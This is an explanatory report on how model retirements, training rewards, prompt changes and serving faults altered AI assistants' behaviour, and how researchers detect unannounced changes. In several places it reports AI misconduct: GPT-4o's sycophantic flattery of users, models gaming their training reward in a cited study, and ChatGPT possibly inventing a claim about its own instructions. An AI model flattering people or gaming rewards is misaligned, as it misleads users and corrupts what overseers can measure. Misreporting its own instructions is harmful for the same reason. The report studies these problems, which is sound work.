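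Sam Altman was uncomfortable with how attached people had become to particular models. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025), he wrote that this attachment felt "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after bringing it back. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Business and university customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

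*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users, so this could still mean several hundred thousand people a day. The figure also understates how popular the model was among those who could choose it, because most users were on the free plan and could not.

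OpenAI retired GPT-4o the day before Valentine's Day, and the date was painful for some of the remaining users. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes Chris Smith, who had spent the previous Valentine's Day with Sol, his ChatGPT companion, photographing the moon through a telescope.

### Replika and the study of 54,861 posts

A smaller company had set off a similar reaction two years earlier. About half the users of Replika, an AI companion app, had a romantic relationship with their companion. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. If the company did not meet the authority's requirements within 20 days, it faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

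Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play, a feature for paying subscribers. It made these changes worldwide, although the order concerned only Italians. Companions that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had signed up before February return to their old companions. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned there.

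A 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared this update with the arrival of GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) summarised the results. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and the 30 days after each update. They classified the posts by tone and main emotion, and recorded whether the writer expressed a loss or mentioned mental health.

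The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss became more common on both. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts about losing an attachment, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

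The timing makes this better evidence than a collection of distressing anecdotes, because users' existing problems cannot explain why a forum's tone changed so much around a date the company chose. The larger rise for Replika also makes sense, since people use that app for intimacy and subscribers had paid for the feature it removed.

The 33% covers every kind of negative post, so it does not show that a third of ChatGPT's users were grieving. GPT-5's launch gave people other reasons to be annoyed, including the router that failed on its first day. The 15% is a share of only the posts about losing an attachment. The share of negative posts can also rise because unhappy people post more, even if no more people are unhappy. De Freitas pointed out that the researchers measured language and made no clinical diagnoses, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users. He expected the average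 person to react less strongly.

The attachment was not necessarily harmful. De Freitas told Boles that it can give people a sense of security and support, but he worried that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions.

People become attached to ChatGPT even though its maker sells it as a general assistant. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), which analysed a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that these relationships often began by accident while people were using a chatbot for practical tasks. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, lists model updates among the things that can disrupt such relationships. Users tried to preserve a companion's personality by writing instructions for how it should behave.

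### What the #Keep4o protesters objected to

Users protested the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. Some people had given it a name, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described depending on it for practical reasons. These users had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved and found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable. About 6% expressed both.

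Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai tested whether complaints about lost choice tended to appear with demands for rights, such as consent or a say in OpenAI's decisions. Such demands appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% in posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts. Grief was about equally common whether or not a post complained about choice.

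OpenAI could probably have avoided some of the anger by leaving GPT-4o in the menu from the start, although that would not have made anyone less attached to it. Lai's data cannot prove this, because posts in which people complain about being forced are likely to mention rights anyway. The sample is also narrow, since the posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and people who use a protest hashtag have already decided to protest.

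*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,000 posts that could be sorted by theme. The two largest themes, people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI, together made up 30% of these posts. Just under 10% were about user rights and the governance of AI. Posters also discussed how much notice OpenAI gave and whether the replacement was ready.

Users who complained that the new model was cold may have been reacting more to its manner than to a loss of care. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, concludes that the models' empathy was not what changed. It treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new model was worse. That interpretation fits many of the posts Lai collected, but it is unfair to people who had lost a tool they used for work.

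### Correcting a default that people are attached to

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and the experiments give some reason to think that its users benefited. But this correction reached everyone at once, including people who relied on GPT-4o's manner for comfort. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found that some people who were isolated, traumatised or mentally ill sought affirmation from ChatGPT. They argue against removing sycophancy entirely.

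Nobody has measured whether flattery or its removal harmed more users, or which harm was worse. Companies hear much more from people who miss an old model, because those people know what they have lost and can organise under a hashtag. Most people who get bad advice from a flattering model never find out, like the students who blamed their own questions. A company that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to restore too much flattery.

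Delay also makes a correction more painful, so it is kindest to correct a default before release or, failing that, in the first few days. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant over time, even though it kept no memory of earlier chats. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version after four days, before many people could have grown attached to it, and no protest like #Keep4o followed. Users had experienced GPT-4o's milder agreeableness for months by the time GPT-5 arrived.

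After that time has passed, a company can correct the default but keep the old version as an option. New users and people who never change a setting then get the better model, while those who depend on the old one can leave it when they are ready. This also respects people who prefer the old version for their work. A later model cannot fully replace it for them because chance affects the personality each training run produces, as an OpenAI developer explained in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* (2026). OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers after February 2026, so the cost of keeping it cannot have been prohibitive.

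The main argument against keeping a flattering model available is that the people who choose it may be the ones it harms most. Their choice is weak evidence that it is good for them, since participants in the *Science* experiments often described the sycophantic assistant as objective and honest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If protest can save a model, a company could find its most ingratiating products the hardest to withdraw. This is a good reason to withdraw such a model eventually, but a weaker reason to do so suddenly.

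The danger of the fault should matter too. A version that congratulates people for stopping their medication should be removed at once, even if users like it. GPT-4o as it stood in August 2025 was less urgent, and OpenAI evidently agreed, since it kept the model available to paying users for another six months. But if the model was safe enough for them, safety cannot explain why free users lost it immediately.

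A limited period of access, with an end date announced at the start, seems the best compromise. A paper by MIT Media Lab researchers, summarised in the OpenAI forum post *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, provides some support for this. The researchers studied Reddit communities for users of AI companions. People who thought a loss might be reversible often got stuck trying to recreate the old personality, while those who saw it as final were more likely to grieve and move on. People also found more closure when they ended the relationship themselves. The researchers recommend advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of old chats, but have not tested these ideas with users.

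OpenAI did only part of this. It gave subscribers six months to leave GPT-4o at their own pace, but they learned the end date only 15 days in advance.

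## 2026: small changes to training and prompts with wide effects

In late April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each explained behaviour that had puzzled their users for weeks or months. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude Code had become worse, and OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins in unrelated answers. Both companies had made only small changes. Anthropic had altered a setting, some memory management and two sentences of a prompt, and OpenAI had rewarded a playful style in one optional personality.

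### How goblins got into ChatGPT's answers

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't especially alarmed, since the words appeared in metaphors and a single "little goblin" could be charming.

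The habit grew with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at which answers mentioned goblins. ChatGPT then had an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

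A request for playfulness doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in particular. OpenAI used Codex, its assistant for programmers, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. The reward signal that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. OpenAI had not meant to reward this, just as it had not meant to reward flattery with the thumbs-up signal in 2025.

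Still, a third of the goblin mentions were in answers to people who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. The absolute increases could still have been very different. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 4% to 8% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.05% to 0.1% without it.

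OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes still more inclined to produce the word.

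Reusing answers in step 4 can carry a habit from one model to the next, because a new model may learn from answers an older one wrote. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing, though it relies on the company's own data. OpenAI wrote only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. It did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test.

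### Why a rollback could not remove the goblins

A rollback works when the maker has a recent version without the fault. OpenAI had no such version, because the habit had built up over several models. Staff first saw it clearly in GPT-5.1, but it may have started earlier. By the time of the investigation in March 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-5, the model before GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT. Bringing it back would have taken months of improvements away from users to get rid of a few words.

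Starting the next model from older weights would not have kept the goblins out, because they were also in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, and that training keeps such answers as examples twice as often as others. A model that imitates those examples will mention goblins in about two answers per thousand. The rate roughly doubles with each round and reaches about 3% after five. If the company then stops favouring goblins, the rate stops rising but doesn't fall, because about 3% of the examples still contain them. This is why OpenAI had to filter the creature words out of its training data as well as remove the reward.

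OpenAI also retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Like the Sunday-night patch against flattery in 2025, the instruction suppressed the behaviour without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that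 lets Codex users who like the goblins remove the instruction.

The episode prompted outside researchers to study why some habits spread beyond the prompt a model learned them under. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models, each under a single system prompt, to include the word "Goblin" in their answers, then tested them under other prompts. They repeated this with sycophancy and two other habits, using 15 training prompts and two base models, for a total of 120 trained models.

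A habit tended to spread further when the training prompt evoked a character close to the helpful assistant the model plays without special instructions. The researchers measured closeness from the model's internal activity before training. They measured a habit's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the usual assistant character and the habit's narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

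When the model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. When it learned the habit under a playful prompt, goblin mentions remained mostly confined to that prompt, where they were about 62 percentage points more common than under the others. OpenAI similarly found goblin mentions concentrated in answers from its Nerdy personality. This suggests that rewarding one eccentric personality may not be enough to spread a habit far.

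Zhao and colleagues found that habits a model learned under particular prompts spread further if they had first trained it without a special prompt, even when that first round taught it something different. Companies usually train their models in many rounds, so a reward's effects might stay contained in one model but spread in its successor.

These experiments show a possible mechanism but don't establish what happened at OpenAI. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and they learned "Goblin" by imitating examples rather than through a reward. The researchers also tested a remedy that penalises a model during training for drifting from a chosen reference character. In a reinforcement-learning test, this cut the rate at which the model gamed its reward from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, while keeping the gains in accuracy. If the method works on large models, a company could reward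 a playful style in one personality with less risk of affecting the others.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code's problems were harder to diagnose than the goblins because there was no odd word to count. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The weights had not changed. The changes also affected Anthropic's Claude Cowork product and the toolkit developers use to build their own agents, but not developers using the models through the API.

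**Lower reasoning effort, 4 March to 7 April.** Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium after its tests showed slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It decided that the trade-off was worthwhile and explained the change in a dialog box at the time.

Most users stayed on medium even after the later notices. Some may have been content with it, and others may have ignored the notices. Many probably had no good way to judge what they were missing, because they could see how long an answer took but not the better answer the model would have written with more thought. Users who gave feedback told Anthropic they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks. Anthropic restored high effort for most models and set Opus 4.7, its newest, to a level called "xhigh".

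OpenAI, by contrast, kept its deliberate cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time when it corrected the accidental one in February 2026. It had made the first deliberate cut because it observed that users preferred faster responses.

**Discarded reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires when a session is idle, and the model then has to process the whole history again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained, in a comment relayed by InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, that for someone with 900,000 tokens of history, a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of their usage allowance.

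Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and used tools strangely. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than they expected.

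The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a trial by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions resumed after being idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the same code. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

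Opus 4.7 wrote at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. From 16 to 20 April, new lines in its prompt capped the length of its final answers and limited the text it wrote between tool calls to 25 words. A tool call is a step in which the model uses another program, for example to search files. The model rereads what it wrote between these steps as it continues, so the limit may have cut useful working notes as well as unnecessary comments.

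Anthropic's usual evaluations had shown no decline. The 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of tests, which the company ran while removing lines from the prompt one by one. The drop was small and on one test, and Anthropic wrote that the limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes.

InfoQ also cited a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the limit. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which isn't in the two sentences Anthropic removed, so it may come from a different instruction.

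### Why the faults looked like a general decline

The three changes overlapped in time and affected different people:

| Period in 2026 | Faults in effect | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | People on the default setting |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort and discarded reasoning | People on the default, and anyone who resumed an idle session |
| 7–9 April | Discarded reasoning | Anyone who resumed an idle session |
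| 10–15 April | None | Nobody |
| 16–20 April | Length limit | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code users could have disagreed about when it became worse and what was wrong with it, depending on their settings and habits. A programmer who had chosen high effort and finished each job in one sitting might have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another who left sessions open over lunch could have had trouble for two weeks in spring, followed by several good days. Anthropic's staff were not much better able to identify the problems, since many of them used a different build from the public one. Neither their own use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

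Outside measurements varied in quality. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). This isn't directly comparable with the 3% figure, which concerned only the length limit, because Kennedy's team combined defects, security issues and completed tasks.

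Nolan also cited tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so these tests are not evidence of a decline. Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files is more useful. It found that Claude had moved from researching before editing to editing first, with shallower reasoning. That fits both the lower effort and the discarded reasoning.

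Anthropic made the confusion worse. Nolan reported that in its early replies the company implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Later it said that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit and had listed them in its public changelog. Some customers felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was secretly rationing it.

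Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said that it never intentionally degrades its models. The suspicion was reasonable, because lower effort saves computing power, whatever the motive. The bug that discarded reasoning fits that suspicion less well. Anthropic wanted to make resumed sessions cheaper, but the bug had the opposite effect, because requests that miss the cache take more computing power to process.

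### Anthropic's new controls

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will keep testing what each line does, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Instructions written for one model should apply only to that model. Any change that could make the assistant less intelligent will get a longer trial, wider tests and a gradual rollout. More employees will use exactly the version the public has, and the company will give its automated reviewer more of the related code.

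The prompt tests would probably have caught the length limit, since a similar test eventually did. Employees using the public version would have encountered the discarded reasoning only if they returned to a session after leaving it idle for an hour. The improved code reviewer looks more promising for that bug, since Opus 4.7 later found it.

It is less clear that the new controls would have prevented the lower effort setting, because Anthropic already knew its downside. A gradual rollout would have affected fewer people while complaints came in. But most people stayed on medium effort, so data from a small trial could again have been mistaken for approval.

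Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions to developers. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked the company to announce every change to the prompt, but it did not promise to do so.

### Claude's serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic had investigated a similar run of complaints the year before. It traced them to faults in the systems that run the models, so whether a request went wrong depended on where Anthropic processed it. Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Stray foreign words appeared only on Anthropic's own API, in requests that ran on one type of chip.

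Another fault affected how the software chose the next word. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, which returned completely wrong results on some configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August 2025, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September, then for Opus 3 on 12 September after reports from users.

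A default setting or a line in a prompt goes out with every request unless the user overrides it, so testers can examine its effect on any machine, but they can miss a serving fault if their requests happen to reach healthy servers. On 29 August 2025 a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. Its evaluations had not shown the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

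Once Anthropic had found these faults, they were fairly simple to fix. Engineers could correct the routing or restore earlier software without retraining the model.

Anthropic promised in September 2025 to develop more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the systems the public uses. Half a year later, its evaluations still failed at first to reproduce the problems Claude Code's users were reporting. Anthropic did not necessarily break its promise, which was mainly about faults in serving the model, but tests built to find those faults may not detect a bad setting or a faulty way of storing the model's reasoning.

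### ChatGPT stops using people's names

OpenAI often adjusts ChatGPT's tone, and not always in the same direction. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Nineteen days later it updated the same model again, describing the new answers as "more measured and grounded in tone".

ChatGPT's use of people's names followed a similar course. In September 2026, some users complained on Reddit that it addressed them by name at the start of nearly every reply. OpenAI instructed the model to use names less. After GPT-6.2 arrived in November, a user reported that ChatGPT had not used their name once in six conversations, although it knew the name. In another case, it used generic pet names although it remembered the person's preferred nickname.

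Keverenge reported that ChatGPT told some users it had instructions to avoid using their names unless asked. ChatGPT may have made this up, but it fits what OpenAI's Justin Bleuel admitted, that the company had overcorrected. Bleuel did not explain how a request made to one model affected the next. OpenAI may have kept the same instruction, which GPT-6.2 then followed more strictly. Anthropic plans to tie such instructions to particular models to avoid that kind of problem. The habit could also have passed through training data, as the goblins did.

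By 8 December OpenAI was rolling out a fix so that ChatGPT would use names "naturally" again. The fix will have to avoid bringing back the habit people complained about in September.

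## Unannounced changes and how outsiders detect them

ChatGPT's users could easily tell that it had stopped using their names, but it is much harder to tell from a few answers that an assistant has become more cautious or describes a policy less favourably than it did last month. Researchers look for such changes by regularly asking an assistant the same questions and comparing the answers. They have found several changes that no company had announced, and some still have no known cause.

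### Repeated questions and ordinary variation

In an early comparison of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models' behaviour had changed substantially, according to Vasilyev (2026) in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*.

Comparing answers from two dates can show that a model changed, but not when it changed or whether the change was sudden. To learn that, researchers need a long series of answers, which they must collect as they go because nobody can query ChatGPT as it was last month. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, give the example of someone who asks ChatGPT whether they can vote in their state's primary election. The answer may differ from the one ChatGPT gave a week or a month earlier, and a scholar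 who later wants to study how such answers affected voting cannot recover them.

Researchers also have to allow for random variation in a model's answers, which they can measure by asking each question twice within a few minutes. If answers from different weeks differ by much more than that, something else is probably responsible. An update usually causes a sudden, lasting change rather than a gradual drift. News that the assistant finds on the web or an edit to the researchers' own questions can also cause a lasting change. Researchers therefore finish by comparing the date of each change with the dates of product releases, published prompt changes and news events.

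### Three steps during the 2024 election

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the presidential election and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. The project collected over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. It cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google.

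Eight of the models had no internet access, so the campaign itself could not change their answers. The researchers also set these models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. At that setting, a model should always choose the most probable word.

To compare answers with different wording, the researchers used a small language model that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists *u* and *v* is 1 − (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For each question, they measured the distance between each day's answer and the average for the whole period. A step is a sudden, lasting change in this distance across many questions.

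They found three clear steps, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. OpenAI's records explain the last one. Around 2 October, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from a version dated 13 May 2024 to one dated 6 August. Only GPT-4o's answers changed that day.

The two September steps have no known cause. On 3 September several GPT and Claude models changed together, while Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The change was obvious in answers to questions about predictions and exit polls, but not in answers about how the election works. Before the change, when asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said that an accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards it typically apologised first, then said it could not predict the result. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but it persisted across many questions.

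OpenAI and Anthropic might both have tightened their election safeguards in early September, but doing so on the same day would be a strange coincidence. The researchers had also requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 20 June, whose weights should not have changed. The researchers' own software may have changed instead. They began using a different Perplexity model on 3 September, which probably required an edit to their code. If they accidentally changed some questions at the same time, that could have affected several companies' models at once. This explanation is also incomplete, because Gemini's behaviour should also have changed.

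Answers fluctuated from day to day even at temperature zero, the setting that turns off deliberate randomness, and Cen and colleagues could not explain why. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a likely cause. Servers process many people's requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Researchers therefore have to repeat their questions even at temperature zero.

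Limiting the length of answers to save money can also hide a change. Cen and colleagues cut off answers after 128 tokens. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search often used up those tokens restating the question, which is probably why its answers looked so alike and showed none of the steps.

In *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks with 200 questions based on real regulatory changes. The answers stayed generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026), Aksoy, Weber and colleagues compared four GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and found a similar shift, in that the newer models seemed less left-leaning.

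Many of the shifts that Nogueira and colleagues measured coincided with new releases, so the apparently gradual drift over 36 weeks may be partly a series of small steps. Researchers who ask questions weekly can date a step only to within seven days, which makes it harder to distinguish the effect of a release from that of an unannounced change in the same week.

### Five chatbots over 30 days

Cen and colleagues used programming interfaces because chat apps limited the number of questions and personalised the answers. Vasilyev, an independent researcher, used chat apps and asked far fewer questions. Vasilyev's test ran from 13 September to 12 October 2026 and covered five configurations: Mistral's assistant Vibe in its "Think" mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at high and at maximum effort.

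Twice a day, each configuration judged 40 actions by US presidents from Obama to Trump's second term, and 15 hypothetical reforms. It scored each action from −5 to +5 for its effect on Americans over 50 years, and each reform from 1 to 5. It also rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a short reason. This produced 16,500 judgments. Every run used a new temporary chat, so earlier conversations could not affect it.

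Each day, the second run immediately followed the first and used an identical prompt. The two scores for the same action differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The differences between scores from consecutive days were 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the daily change in the order of the items, because a single day of news could hardly alter a judgment of something Obama did.

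The data contain three larger changes. The clearest came on 27 September, when Mistral renamed its app's incognito mode "Temporary chat". The separate Think option disappeared the next day.

| Mistral's judgments | 13–26 September | 27 September–12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments on actions | 30.8 characters | 89.5 characters |
| Average size of action scores, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
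| Confidence about actions | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Average reform score | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Confidence about reforms | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Difference between the day's two runs | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Mistral had announced part of this in its release notes, saying that it was merging two interfaces and moving accounts to the new version in phases from 14 September. The old Think mode used Mistral's Magistral models, according to its documentation, but Mistral does not name the model in the new version's documentation. From 27 September, someone who kept asking for opinions on policy would have received milder and less confident ones, with little on the screen to explain why.

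Vasilyev checked the step with a permutation test. The test starts with the difference between the average for the 14 days before the change and the average for the 16 days after it. A computer then shuffles the 30 daily values, splits them into groups of 14 and 16, and recalculates the difference. If it repeats this a million times and almost never gets a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the step.

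Mistral's confidence about actions was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. There are 145,422,675 ways to choose 14 days out of 30, and only two of them put all the highest values in one group and all the lowest in the other. The daily values fell on 27 September and then stayed at the new level, which rules out a slow decline over the month. The test alone could not rule this out, because it treats the days as interchangeable and a slow decline could also have given a tiny probability.

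Opus 5 changed without any visible sign. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, it gave markedly more neutral judgments at both effort settings.

| Opus 5's judgments of actions | Five unusual days | Other four days before 22 September | From 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of scores, high effort | 2.04 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| Scores of zero, high effort | 8.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
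| Confidence, high effort | 2.68 | 3.16 | 3.18 |
| Average size of scores, maximum effort | 1.97 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| Scores of zero, maximum effort | 14.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Confidence, maximum effort | 2.56 | 3.00 | 3.06 |

Comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became about twice as common on those days. But the comments' length did not change, and when Vasilyev asked Opus how recent its knowledge was, it gave the same answer as on every other day. The system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Opus 5 had not changed since July. The odd behaviour ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5.

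Nobody outside Anthropic knows the cause. The two effort settings changed together, so the cause was probably something they shared. Anthropic might have been running a trial or preparing its servers for the new model, but there is no direct evidence for either.

Vasilyev could not fairly run the permutation test on the five unusual days, because they had attracted attention by being unusual. The five most neutral days out of 30 will differ from the rest even in random data. The test therefore compared all nine days before the Opus 5.5 release with the 21 days from the release onwards, and 11 of 12 measures still differed at the usual 5% level. These measures are not independent, since a less confident model also tends to give milder scores, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

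When asked, Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days in September it gave August. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less effective and less contested. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, it gave January again and its comments returned to their usual length. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but these changed along with its judgments, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

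None of these changes overturned the chatbots' broad judgments. On average, all five configurations rated the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positively and those of both Trump administrations negatively, and they ranked the four in the same order. When two configurations judged the same action on the same day, one rated it positively and the other negatively only 4.3% of the time. After 25 days, the scores from Claude and Gemini had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated different companies' models on a single day. Except with Mistral, a user would have seen a bigger difference by switching to another company's chatbot than by waiting 25 days.

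Stable judgments can still be wrong, and Vasilyev had no correct answers to check them against. The test lasted only a month, used a single English prompt for each set of items and left out ChatGPT. Three of the five configurations came from Anthropic, and Opus 5 helped choose the items it later judged. Such a test also can't show how many other users received the same changes. Mistral moved accounts in phases, so some of its users would have seen the change on a different day.

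### GPT-5 in August and October 2025

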